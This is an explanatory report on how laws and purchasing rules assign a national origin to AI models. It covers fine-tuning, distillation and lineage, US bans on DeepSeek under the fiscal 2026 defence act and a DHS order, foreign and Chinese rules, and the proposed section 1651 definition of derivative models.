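# Restricting AI models by the country where they were trained

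## What does it mean to say that a model comes from a country?

An AI model's country of origin is the country that a law, contract or purchasing policy assigns to it. Some laws and many proposals restrict models on that basis, and most of these are aimed at Chinese models. The label comes from trade in goods, but a language model is harder to assign to a country than a physical product. It is a file of numbers that companies in several countries may have worked on in turn, and identical copies can run on several continents at once. When applied to a model, "national origin" refers to the origin of the product, not the citizenship or ancestry of its engineers.

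### How a model is made

A language model consists mainly of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn a text into a prediction of what comes next. The developer sets them in pre-training by running a vast body of text through the model in small pieces, called tokens, while a training program adjusts the weights slightly whenever the prediction is wrong. DeepSeek-AI's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters, and the company pre-trained it on 33 trillion tokens.

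After pre-training, a model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant. Post-training shapes how it answers and what it refuses. DeepSeek turned its pre-trained model into separate specialist models for several fields, including mathematics and coding. It trained each one on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. DeepSeek then trained one model to reproduce the behaviour of all the specialists and posted the weights on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models.

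Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts. The report also finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when the model runs. Anyone who has the weights can redo the post-training, so a firm with far less money can take a finished model from another country and change it substantially.

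Whether outsiders can obtain a model's weights depends on how it is released. With a hosted service, users send their questions to someone else's servers and never see the weights. The operator can add hidden instructions or filters to the model, which is why *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), a comparison of American and Chinese models, draws conclusions only about the behaviour users see, not the weights alone. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, run them and alter them. Once the weights are out, the developer cannot recall them and, as Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, loses control.

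### How others alter it

Fine-tuning is further training of existing weights on new data, and it can be minor or extensive. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an extensive example. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, started with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor pre-trained it further on a large body of text, mostly code, then briefly fine-tuned it on coding tasks, and then trained it with reinforcement learning.

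Quantization rounds the weights to fewer digits so that the model needs less memory. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, for instance by averaging them. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Unlike the other methods, it can produce a model that contains none of the original model's weights.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on Hugging Face, counts a model as derived if it takes another model's weights and then trains, quantizes or merges them. Sharing an architecture or code is not enough. By this definition, a student model trained from scratch on a teacher model's answers is not derived from any model, although most people would say it comes partly from the teacher. Some US bills have their own definitions of "derivative." A model's base model is the one whose weights it starts from, and its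 lineage is the chain of such models.

Mixed lineages are common. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025* reports an analysis from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, which found that 63 percent of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in September 2025 had Chinese base models. The figure counts uploads, many of which may have few users, so it is weak evidence of how much those models are used. But some models with Chinese bases are commercial products. Wu (2026), in *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*, a survey for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists several, including Tenet, a legal model that the American company Harvey built on Moonshot's Kimi K3. Xinhua has an obvious interest in presenting Chinese models as widely adopted, though the survey draws on the companies' own technical descriptions.

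Of Wu's cases, the hardest for any rule of origin to classify is Inkling, from the American start-up Thinking Machines. It has no Chinese base model, but its architecture largely follows DeepSeek V3, and the company used Kimi K2.5 and other open-weight models to write the examples for its first round of fine-tuning. American models also influence Chinese ones. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) covers both the American products built on Chinese models and American firms' complaint that Chinese rivals copy their models by distillation.

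### Six tests of origin

A rule that restricts models by country has to specify which fact about a model determines its country. The simplest is the developer's home country. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* defines origin this way, as the country of the organisation that developed the model. Outsiders can usually check where a company has its headquarters, but they may disagree about which company is the developer. The General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, faced this problem when it drafted a contract clause for AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June 2026 version distinguishes four roles, which firms in four different countries could fill: training the underlying model or making it available, hosting it, adapting it to a use, and delivering the finished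 product.

A company may be headquartered in one country but owned or controlled from another. The US Commerce Department considers ownership and control in a programme that promotes American AI abroad. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) normally requires the owner of a model's intellectual property to be at least 51 percent owned and controlled by US persons or entities. An open-weight model can instead qualify if an eligible US firm supplies the fine-tuning, deployment, security and support, unless the developer is based in, or majority-owned from, a "country of concern". Listed companies disclose their large shareholders, but private ones often disclose little, and control through contracts or political pressure is even harder to trace from public information.

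A rule could instead go by the location of the computers used for training. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the agency's March draft, came close to this by requiring systems "developed and produced in the United States". The law firm Burr & Forman pointed out in *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* that the draft did not clarify when a system meets that description. Even a rule that covered only computing would need more detail. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* observes that people use "compute sovereignty" to refer to the territory where a data centre stands, the nationality of the firm that owns it, or the nationality of the chip supplier. The place of training is also very hard for outsiders to verify, because the weights do not record it and the public mostly has to rely on the developer's word.

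Classifying a model by the source of its data is even harder. Pre-training text comes from all over the world, and a test based on data would need a rule for whether a Chinese-language page on an American server counts as Chinese. Developers also rarely publish their training texts. The European Union requires them to publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but a summary doesn't list each text and its country. A consistent test would also have to count data written by other models, which would make Inkling slightly Chinese and any Chinese model distilled from an American one slightly American.

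Researchers who track open models tend to assign a model's country by its base model. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) gives each official model family the country of its maker, so Alibaba's Qwen is Chinese and Meta's Llama is American. Later models inherit the country of their base "when the lineage is unambiguous". In everyday use, "Chinese model" likewise means any model whose base was trained by a developer headquartered in China, wherever the model now runs. If the maker declares the base, it typically does so on the model's download page. Otherwise, outsiders have to detect it by technical means.

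The last factor is where the model is hosted, which matters most for where users' data goes and can differ completely from everything above. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, notes that Microsoft told the news site Axios in June 2026 that it was evaluating a fine-tuned DeepSeek V4 on its own Azure cloud. People who run an open-weight model on a laptop host it themselves. Customers of a hosted service generally know which company hosts it and can often get the region written into a contract.

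### One model under every test

Suppose a company in Colorado, with American shareholders, downloads an open-weight model from a developer in China. It fine-tunes the model on rented servers in Norway to answer questions about insurance claims. Its staff write half of the training examples and an American model writes the rest. The company then sells access to the fine-tuned model from the same servers. Under most of the tests, the fine-tuning and the base model come from different countries.

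| Test | Looking at the fine-tuning | Looking at the base model's training |
|---|---|---|
| Home of the developer | United States | China |
| Ownership and control | United States | China, if the developer's owners are Chinese |
| Where the computers stood | Norway | Probably China; outsiders cannot tell |
| Source of the data | United States, half of it machine-written | Many countries, mostly undisclosed |
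| Base model | China | China |
| Place of hosting | Norway | Norway |

The insurance model can therefore correctly be called American, Chinese or Norwegian, depending on the criterion. If the company moves the file to a data centre in Virginia, the hosting country becomes the United States, but the model's replies stay exactly the same.

The official drafts do not agree about it either. GSA's March text banned any AI component "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities", which plainly includes the Chinese base. In the June text, GSA asks contractors only to "maximize" their use of models that US-incorporated firms develop, manage and operate. Crowell & Moring report that this text allows incidental foreign components, including open-source ones, if they pose no security or foreign-control risk. A contractor could argue that the base model is incidental, though that would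 be an odd way to describe it. The export programme would probably reject the model because a Chinese firm developed the open weights. The Colorado company could best reply that its fine-tuning made it the developer of a new model.

### The customs comparison

For US government purchasing, a product made from materials of more than one country belongs to the country that last "substantially transformed" it, meaning that it became a new article with a different "name, character, or use". US Customs and Border Protection applies this test to ordinary software. *Country of Origin of Unifyia Platform Software* (2025) concerned a security program for which a team in India had written 80 percent of the source code, the human-readable instructions. An automated system in the United States then compiled the code into a form computers can execute. The agency held that the last substantial transformation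 took place in the United States. It reached the same result in *Notice of Issuance of Final Determination Concerning FLY Server* (2025), where developers in China had done most of the coding and a US team compiled it.

Merely downloading software onto a device may not change the device's country of origin. Davis Wright Tremaine (2016), a law firm, describes a cable assembled in China that did nothing until someone in the United States downloaded Chinese software onto it. Customs still called it a product of China. By analogy, a Chinese model copied unaltered to an American server should still count as Chinese.

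Quantization and compiling both convert a file from one form to another, but source code cannot run until someone compiles it, whereas a model's weights do the same job before and after quantization rounds them. Fine-tuning is the contested case. Tenet has a new name and a narrower use than Kimi K3, and by Harvey's figures, as Wu reports them, it completes nearly twice as many full legal tasks. It also keeps most of the original's general legal knowledge. A lawyer could use these facts to argue either that the model's character had changed or that it had not.

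Regulators have tried to draw such a line by measuring computation. In the European Union, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one, with the legal duties that follow, only if it uses more than one-third of the original training compute. The usual rule of thumb for pre-training is six operations per token for each parameter in use, and DeepSeek's larger V4 model uses 49 billion parameters at a time. That gives roughly 10²⁵ operations for the original training, so a modifier would have to train the model on about 11 trillion more tokens to cross the EU threshold, far more than the insurance company would use.

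A January 2025 US rule on exports of chips and models set a higher threshold. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a model built on published open weights was exempt from control unless the added training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of what the most advanced open-weight model had needed, whichever was greater. The lower of those possible limits is about two and a half times the operations used in all of the pre-training of DeepSeek's model. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in a database of AI policy, lists the rule as defunct.

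Neither government wrote its threshold to settle origin, and computation is a doubtful proxy for it. Computation measures how much work the later firm did, but a legislator who worries about Chinese censorship or a hidden flaw wants to know what remains of the earlier firm's work. A small amount of well-aimed training might remove the problem, while a very large amount of training on insurance claims might leave it in place. Under customs law, what remains doesn't matter, because a product's earlier origin stops counting once the product has been substantially transformed.

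## Which rules already restrict models by origin?

The rules now in force name a company, nearly always DeepSeek, and bar public bodies from using its products. This mostly avoids the question of when a model stops being Chinese. The American rules apply to federal agencies, state governments and the firms that sell to them, so a private business can still run a Chinese model for its own customers. The bans differ mainly in scope. A ban may cover only the phone app, any service on DeepSeek's servers, or also the model weights, including weights that someone else has altered.

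### Section 1532 and the Defense Department

The broadest statute is section 1532 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual US defence policy law, which took effect on 18 December 2025. The section, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to require the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and devices. From the same deadline, 17 January 2026, contractors may not use such AI to perform contracts with the department, though they may still use it for other work. For example, section 1532 does not prevent a software firm's engineers from using a DeepSeek model to write code for a supermarket chain, but it bars them from using the model on code for the Navy.

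Covered AI includes anything that DeepSeek developed. It also includes anything from High Flyer, the Hangzhou hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, or from a company that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it directly or indirectly holds at least 20 percent. Funding and support have no minimum, so a start-up that sold High Flyer a 5 percent stake would count as "funded by" it. The 20 percent rule therefore matters mainly when High Flyer holds shares through intermediaries or buys them from an earlier investor, since that purchase puts no money into the company. Under either test, a contractor has to find out what a private Chinese fund has invested in.

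The ban extends to "successor" AI, a term that section 1532 does not define. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security*, a law firm's guide for contractors, warns that the term's breadth raises "potentially complex questions". Read narrowly, it means DeepSeek's own next release. The grammar supports this reading, because the successor must also be "developed by" DeepSeek, but the term then adds almost nothing, since the ban already covers every DeepSeek model. Read broadly, it includes models that other firms build from DeepSeek's weights. A government lawyer may not need the broad reading for a fine-tuned model, because anyone who runs one is arguably still using AI that DeepSeek developed. The ban is harder to apply to a student model that an American company trained on DeepSeek's answers, because that model contains none of DeepSeek's weights and the section mentions neither distillation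 nor derivative models.

Contractors have a financial reason to read the definition cautiously. Freshfields expects the department to make them certify compliance, down to subcontractors and suppliers. A false certification could bring liability under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money. A supplier that does not know its product's base model would risk that liability by signing.

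The Secretary can waive the bans case by case for scientific research, for testing and analysis needed for national security, for counterterrorism and other military operations, and for "mission critical functions", which could cover a great deal. When he grants a waiver, he must take the steps he considers necessary to reduce the risk.

Public documents do not make clear how far the department has carried this out. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), an April briefing for Congress, describes the section's requirements but mentions no guidance or waivers under it. This is weak evidence of inaction, because the briefing does not track compliance with the act's other AI provisions either, and the department could have ordered the removal through internal instructions.

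### The Chinese developers that section 1532 does not ban

Section 1532 treats the rest of China's AI industry far more lightly. It defines a "covered artificial intelligence company" as one that produces or provides AI models or applications and meets any of several conditions. The company may be legally based in a covered nation (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea) or be under such a nation's ownership, control or influence without safeguards to mitigate it. It may also be on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies or the Commerce Department's Consolidated Screening List, which combines several US export and sanctions lists. Because the screening list names firms from many countries, a company could meet the definition without any tie to a covered nation.

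For these companies the Secretary's only duty was to "consider" issuing guidance within the same 30 days. Under this part, contractors would have to stop using Alibaba's Qwen models on defence work only if the Secretary determined that the models pose a national security risk and then issued the guidance. Published summaries often miss this. The Congressional Research Service describes section 1532 as prohibiting systems from covered nations outright, and Freshfields counts the whole class as covered AI. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, correctly says that the act bans the DeepSeek and High Flyer models and tells the Secretary to consider the others. The automatic ban therefore does not cover a contractor's coding tool built on Moonshot's Kimi, unless High Flyer has a stake in Moonshot or has supported it.

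Another law restricts some of the same companies as suppliers. According to a Department of Defense purchasing memo, section 805 of the fiscal 2024 defence act prohibits the department from signing or extending contracts to buy goods, services or technology from a Chinese military company. Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's list of these companies grew to 188 in June 2026, including Alibaba and Baidu. Alibaba denied military ties and threatened to sue. The rule covers contracts with the company, so it probably does not stop a defence office from downloading Qwen's free weights, which involves no purchase from Alibaba.

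The following month the department eased one effect of the listing. Another law bars the department from dealing with firms whose lobbyists also represent Chinese military companies. *Class Deviation 2026-O0025, Revision 2* (2026), a temporary change to defence purchasing rules, exempts Alibaba from military-company status for that lobbying rule only, so American contractors can share a lobbyist with it. Alibaba otherwise stays on the list and in the wider class of section 1532.

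The administration had not put DeepSeek on the Entity List by mid-June 2026 either. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved the listing but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A listing would require American suppliers to get a licence before exporting to DeepSeek, but it would not by itself stop anyone in the United States from running DeepSeek's weights.

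### Intelligence and civilian agencies

The same defence act contains a much narrower rule for the intelligence agencies. Section 6604, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write standards requiring the removal of "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service". The standards apply to national security systems, including those contractors run for the agencies, and must include exceptions for research and national security purposes. The section does not mention High Flyer, models or weights.

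An intelligence agency that installed DeepSeek's weights on an isolated server could therefore argue that it was not using the application. The neighbouring section 6603 supports that argument, because it deals with "publicly available models hosted in classified environments", according to the act's table of contents (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2025). Congress evidently knew the difference between an app and a model that an agency hosts itself, and it chose to name the app in section 6604.

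The latest and widest ban covers civilian agencies. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued it on 24 July 2026 under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets three officials exclude a risky supplier after an interagency council has reviewed it. According to Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain*, the Director of National Intelligence acts for intelligence agencies, DHS for civilian agencies and the Defense Department for its own. The first order under the act, from the Director of National Intelligence, concerned Acronis, a Swiss software company, so the procedure is not limited to Chinese products.

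The DHS order became public only in October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), which quotes the official notice at length, reports that agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates at once. They must also remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". No other American rule discussed here covers other companies' products so explicitly. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) adds that the order does not ban the use of DeepSeek by private businesses or individuals.

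The reasons DHS gave are narrower than the order. Most concern the hosted service: DeepSeek's servers are in China, Chinese law gives the authorities broad access to company infrastructure, and the app collects personal data and may track users. The only reason in the order that applies to weights on an American server is a warning that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Chan (2026), in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*, reports that Beijing replied that Washington was "overstretching" the concept of national security.

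Agencies may request an exception within 60 days of the order's issuance, with a "compelling justification" such as harm to a mission-critical function. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS, decides whether to grant it. The notice is unclear about how to count the 60 days, but if they ran from 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before vendors could read the order in the Federal Register. The order also excludes civilian agencies' national security systems.

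These rules would apply differently to the fine-tuned DeepSeek V4 that Microsoft was evaluating on its own cloud in June 2026. Section 6604 probably doesn't cover it, because it isn't DeepSeek's app and need not send anything to DeepSeek's servers. A civilian agency would have to remove it as a third-party product. Under section 1532, the outcome depends on whether fine-tuned weights are still AI that DeepSeek "developed", and a cautious contractor would assume they are.

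### Early bans by agencies and states

Federal offices and state governments acted long before Congress. The DeepSeek app became the most downloaded in the United States in late January 2025, and within days the Navy and NASA told staff not to use DeepSeek. Texas banned it from government devices on 31 January, and New York and Virginia followed in February. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes the speed of the official response as remarkable and compares the concerns with those behind the earlier federal purchasing ban on telecommunications equipment from Huawei.

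The early state orders were mostly device rules, modelled on the TikTok bans that many states already had. An IT office can enforce such a rule by blocking an app and a web address. Finding a DeepSeek derivative inside an American vendor's product would be much harder, and most of the orders did not require it.

### Other governments

Several other governments restricted DeepSeek in 2025, and they too mostly limited its use by officials. On 31 January, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told government agencies and critical infrastructure operators not to use it, citing the risk of data being sent to China. On 4 February, Australia's Department of Home Affairs ordered federal bodies to remove DeepSeek "products, applications and web services" and prevent their use. The word "products" could include downloaded weights, though the rest of the phrase suggests software that connects to the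 company. In July, the Czech cyber security agency warned against DeepSeek's apps, websites and APIs, and the government barred the state administration from using them. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February over data collection and possible leaks, the Korea Times reports.

Italy's order against DeepSeek applied the European Union's general privacy law rather than a rule about origin, although press reports often list Italy alongside these countries. On 30 January 2025 the Italian data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. An American or Italian firm that gave the same answers could have received the same order. The same authority had made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT in Italy in the spring of 2023 and let it return about a month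 later, once OpenAI had changed how it informed users and handled their data.

South Korean ministries blocked DeepSeek on their own computers while the country's privacy regulator examined what the app did with Koreans' data. DeepSeek suspended new downloads in mid-February 2025 and resumed them in late April after revising its privacy terms. A company can end a restriction like that by complying, but section 1532 has no procedure for DeepSeek to show that its models are safe and have them readmitted.

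European privacy law does, however, restrict the transfer of personal data to countries without equivalent protection, and the EU has never recognised China as having it. A Chinese firm that stores European users' data in China therefore has a problem that a firm with servers in Ireland does not. The restriction depends on where the data goes, so an American company that kept European users' chats in Shanghai would face the same difficulty, while a Chinese model on a server in Frankfurt would avoid it.

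### China's limits in both directions

China restricts foreign models through a licensing system that on paper treats all providers the same. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, govern services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. If a service provided to the mainland from abroad breaks Chinese law, the measures let the internet regulator call for technical countermeasures, which in practice means blocking the service. American companies are unlikely to register because of the content rules that providers must meet. American companies have also restricted access themselves. OpenAI, for example, cut off API access from China in July 2024.

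The measures exempt organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a Chinese factory may run a foreign open-weight model internally. Technical requirements of February 2024 added that providers of public-facing services could build only on base models that the authorities had registered. This was close to a lineage rule, because a Chinese firm could not offer the public a service built on an unregistered American model, however much it had modified the model. A national standard replaced those requirements in November 2025.

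In 2026 Beijing also began to consider restricting model exports. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) relays a Financial Times report of 21 July that the commerce ministry was consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) on tighter export controls. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, officials had not yet decided anything, and the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China. Uren (2026) suggests a plausible motive in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. Users can strip the safeguards from open weights, and a government that values control was unlikely to stay comfortable with that as the models became better at hacking.

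A formal proposal followed on 16 October. It would add 40 technologies to China's export-control catalogue, prohibiting the export of 14 and restricting 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Twenty-three of them concern AI. The proposal would prohibit exporting core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that restrictions could apply to models with 2 trillion or more parameters, or with certain world-leading capabilities. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are above that size, while DeepSeek's V4, at 1.6 trillion, is below it. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports the official position that the revision is routine and not aimed at any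 particular country.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts access through apps, websites and programming interfaces, as well as technology already released as open source. The draft would also simplify licences for open-source exports, which suggests that a new open-weight release above the threshold would need a licence. Consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters had to register certain transfers from the day the draft appeared. If the ministry adopts the draft as written, Chinese hosted services will stay freely available abroad, but the largest new weights may not. Foreign governments worried about data would prefer the opposite, because they can run weights on their own machines but cannot inspect servers in China.

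### The rules side by side

| Rule | Test of origin | What it restricts | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532, main ban | Developed by DeepSeek, High Flyer or a company High Flyer owns, funds, supports or holds 20 percent of | All such AI, weights included, on Defense Department systems and in contractors' defence work | Case-by-case waivers for research, testing, military operations and mission-critical functions |
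| Section 1532, wider class | Developer's home or control in a covered nation, or presence on a US list | Nothing until the Secretary finds a risk and issues guidance | Same waivers |
| Section 805 | Company on the Pentagon's military-company list | Defence contracts with that company | Probably does not reach free downloads |
| Section 6604 | The DeepSeek app, or a successor app or service | Use on intelligence agencies' national security systems | Research and national security |
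| DHS order of July 2026 | DeepSeek, its affiliates, or third-party products built on DeepSeek | Purchase and use by federal civilian agencies | Exceptions on written request; national security systems excluded |
| Early US state bans | DeepSeek by name | Mainly the app and website on state devices | Private users unaffected |
| Taiwan, Australia, Czech Republic and South Korea, government use | DeepSeek by name | Mainly apps and hosted services in public bodies; also critical infrastructure in Taiwan | Ordinary private users unaffected |
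| Italian and South Korean privacy action | None; the company's handling of data | Service to local users | South Korean downloads resumed after changes |
| China's 2023 measures | Registration for all, with added powers over services from abroad | Generative AI offered to the mainland public | Use that is not offered to the public |
| China's draft export controls | Technology leaving China, by size, capability or training data | Transfer of the largest or most sensitive models abroad | Hosted access and technology already public |

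## What would the current proposals add?

The most detailed pending proposal is section 1651 of S. 4784, the Senate's version of the defence policy act for fiscal 2027. It would amend section 1532, the Defense Department's ban on DeepSeek, to cover ten more Chinese developers. It would also cover any model with a "material part" taken from one of theirs, even if an American company built it. Other bills would extend restrictions to all federal agencies or to private companies. The administration also drafted restrictions on private use but dropped them.

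### Where the defence bill stands

Congress passes a defence policy act every year, and the two chambers start from separate bills. The House started with *H. R. 8800* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which its Armed Services Committee reported to the full House on 15 June. By mid-October the House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

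A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. It appears to be the compromise between the chambers, because it is a new bill that combines the defence provisions with intelligence, State Department, water and forestry acts, and it provides for a joint explanatory statement, in which negotiators explain what they agreed. On that date it still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

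Section 1651 will take effect only if the enacted version includes it, and negotiators often narrow or drop what one committee proposed. The wording discussed here is the Senate committee's.

### Ten more developers

The bill text on Bill Sponsor, a website that republishes legislation, names Baidu, Zhipu AI, Moonshot AI, 01.AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, ByteDance and Xiaomi. The automatic ban on DeepSeek's models would also cover these companies' models, with the same waivers. Contractors could still use them in civilian work, as they can with DeepSeek's.

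The amendment also supports the narrow reading of the current law. The Senate committee would have had little reason to name ten more Chinese companies if section 1532 already prohibited all AI from covered nations, which is how the Congressional Research Service describes it. Tech Times reports that Alibaba and Baidu have been unable to win defence contracts since 30 June 2026. The amendment would extend the restriction on them to free downloads of their models.

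A list of names goes out of date quickly. 01.AI largely stopped training its own large models in early 2025 and turned to building business products on other companies' models. The list also omits Chinese developers that do train large models, such as StepFun and Meituan. The drafting looks hurried too. One entry reads "the Chinese company Mistral-rival Minimax", which seems to come from a news article comparing MiniMax with the French developer Mistral.

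Developers that the bill does not name would stay in section 1532's wider class of "covered artificial intelligence companies". The Secretary of Defense must currently "consider issuing" guidance on these companies' AI. Section 1651 would require him to issue it, and contractors would have to comply 90 days later. He would still have to find a national security risk first, so he would apparently keep some discretion over which companies' products to exclude.

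Contractors using the ten named developers' models might get no such notice. Section 1532's automatic ban has bound contractors since 17 January 2026, and section 1651 adds new names to it without setting a new date. Read literally, the amendment would put a contractor with Qwen in a defence product in breach on the day it became law. The department could grant waivers or a grace period, but contractors could not count on either.

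### Four models under the new definition

Section 1651 defines derivative models, which Section 1532 does not. A model is a derivative if its "weights, parameters, or training outputs" derive "in whole or in material part" from another model, whether through fine-tuning, quantization, distillation, merging or "any other adaptation technique". Any derivative of a named developer's AI would also fall under the automatic ban.

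Four invented models show how far the definition extends. All of them draw on DeepSeek V4, which section 1532 already bans, so any change in the result comes from the new definition:

- An American contractor quantizes V4 so that it fits on a smaller server.
- Another contractor fine-tunes V4 to summarise aircraft maintenance logs.
- A start-up in Ohio trains a small model from scratch on 60 billion tokens of V4's answers and nothing else.
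- A large American laboratory trains a model from scratch on 20 trillion tokens, and V4 wrote 2 percent of them.

| Model | Section 1532 now | With section 1651 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized copy | Banned | Banned |
| US fine-tune | Probably banned, as AI that DeepSeek developed | Banned |
| Small US model trained on V4's answers | Probably allowed | Banned |
| Large US model with 2 percent of such data | Allowed | Unclear |

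The new definition in section 1651 would add little for the quantized copy, since all its weights come from DeepSeek. It would remove a real doubt about the fine-tune, because a contractor can argue today that its own training made it the developer of a new model. That argument would no longer help, since the weights would still derive from V4 and the definition expressly includes fine-tuning.

The bill also sets no amount of further training after which a model stops being a derivative. It has no counterpart to the substantial-transformation test in customs law or to the European Union's compute threshold. A contractor could spend more on its own training than DeepSeek spent on V4 and still have a derivative, if what it kept from the original model was material. Tests showing that the fine-tuned model had lost every trace of Chinese censorship might support a request for a waiver, but the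 model would still count as a derivative.

Section 1651 would change a lot for the Ohio start-up, because it mentions distillation and section 1532 does not. V4 generated all of the training text, so the "material part" requirement is easy to satisfy. Most student models would be harder to classify, because developers usually start from an existing base model or mix a teacher model's answers with other text.

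### What is a "material part"?

How the bill would treat the large laboratory's model depends entirely on this phrase, which the bill does not define. The obvious measure is the share of training text, which is only 2 percent for this model. However, 2 percent of 20 trillion tokens is 400 billion, more than six times what the Ohio start-up used and more than the 300 billion tokens on which OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020. If the department measured materiality by volume instead, the laboratory's model would count as more Chinese than the start-up's.

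The department could instead ask whether the material made a difference to the finished model. This test is closer to the purpose of the ban, but much harder to apply. If the 400 billion tokens are scattered through pre-training and mostly concern programming, removing them might change very little. A far smaller set of answers about Chinese history, used in post-training, could change what the model tells users about Taiwan. To measure the difference directly, the laboratory would have to retrain the model without the disputed text, at great expense.

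"Material" has another meaning in the False Claims Act, which would cover contractors' certifications. There, a statement is material if it could naturally influence the government's decision to pay. That test applies to statements rather than to parts of a model, so it does not fit this case exactly, but a cautious contractor would still consider it. If the department would refuse a model after learning about the 2 percent, the contractor has a strong reason to disclose it, however small the share.

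Thinking Machines' Inkling is a real model with a similar problem. Some of its first fine-tuning examples came from Kimi K2.5, which was made by Moonshot, one of the ten named developers. Inkling's eligibility for defence work would therefore depend on whether those examples were material. Its architecture also draws on DeepSeek's, but that should not matter, because an architecture is a design and contains no weights or outputs.

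### What are "training outputs"?

"Training outputs" is not a standard term in machine learning. It could mean whatever training produces, such as the finished weights and the intermediate versions that developers save, in which case it adds almost nothing to "weights, parameters". It could also mean another model's outputs that a developer trains on. This reading fits the bill's mention of distillation much better, and the drafters probably intended something like it.

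However, if the training material is what has to derive from DeepSeek, a single V4 answer in 20 trillion tokens could make the laboratory's model a derivative, because that answer derives from DeepSeek "in whole". A court would probably avoid this result, since it would leave "material part" with no purpose. The drafters could prevent the argument by requiring that a material part of the model's training, or of its capabilities, come from the other model.

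The definition also applies regardless of what the developer knew or intended. The public web contains a great deal of text that people generated with Chinese models and posted without saying so. A laboratory that collects web pages for pre-training will pick some of it up. Only the word "material" in the definition keeps these traces from counting.

Section 1652, a neighbouring provision, would require contractors to give the department an inventory that includes each model's origin and lineage. The inventory might make an undeclared base model easier to find, but a developer often cannot tell which model wrote a web page.

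The bill treats Chinese text and the output of Chinese models differently. Section 1650 is a rule on labelling sources and does not stop vendors from training on content from any source. If Congress enacted both Section 1650 and the ban, a defence contractor could train its model on articles from China's state media, but training it on a material quantity of Kimi's output, even advice on welding, would bring the model under the ban.

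### How many generations does the ban reach?

Section 1651 covers derivatives of AI from DeepSeek, High Flyer and the ten added companies. It contains no phrase such as "directly derived" and doesn't limit how many generations of derivatives it covers. If the contractor sold its maintenance model to an airline supplier that fine-tuned it again for helicopter engines, the supplier's model would still contain V4's weights, slightly altered. It would therefore derive from V4 as well as from the maintenance model. The same reasoning would apply after a tenth round of fine-tuning.

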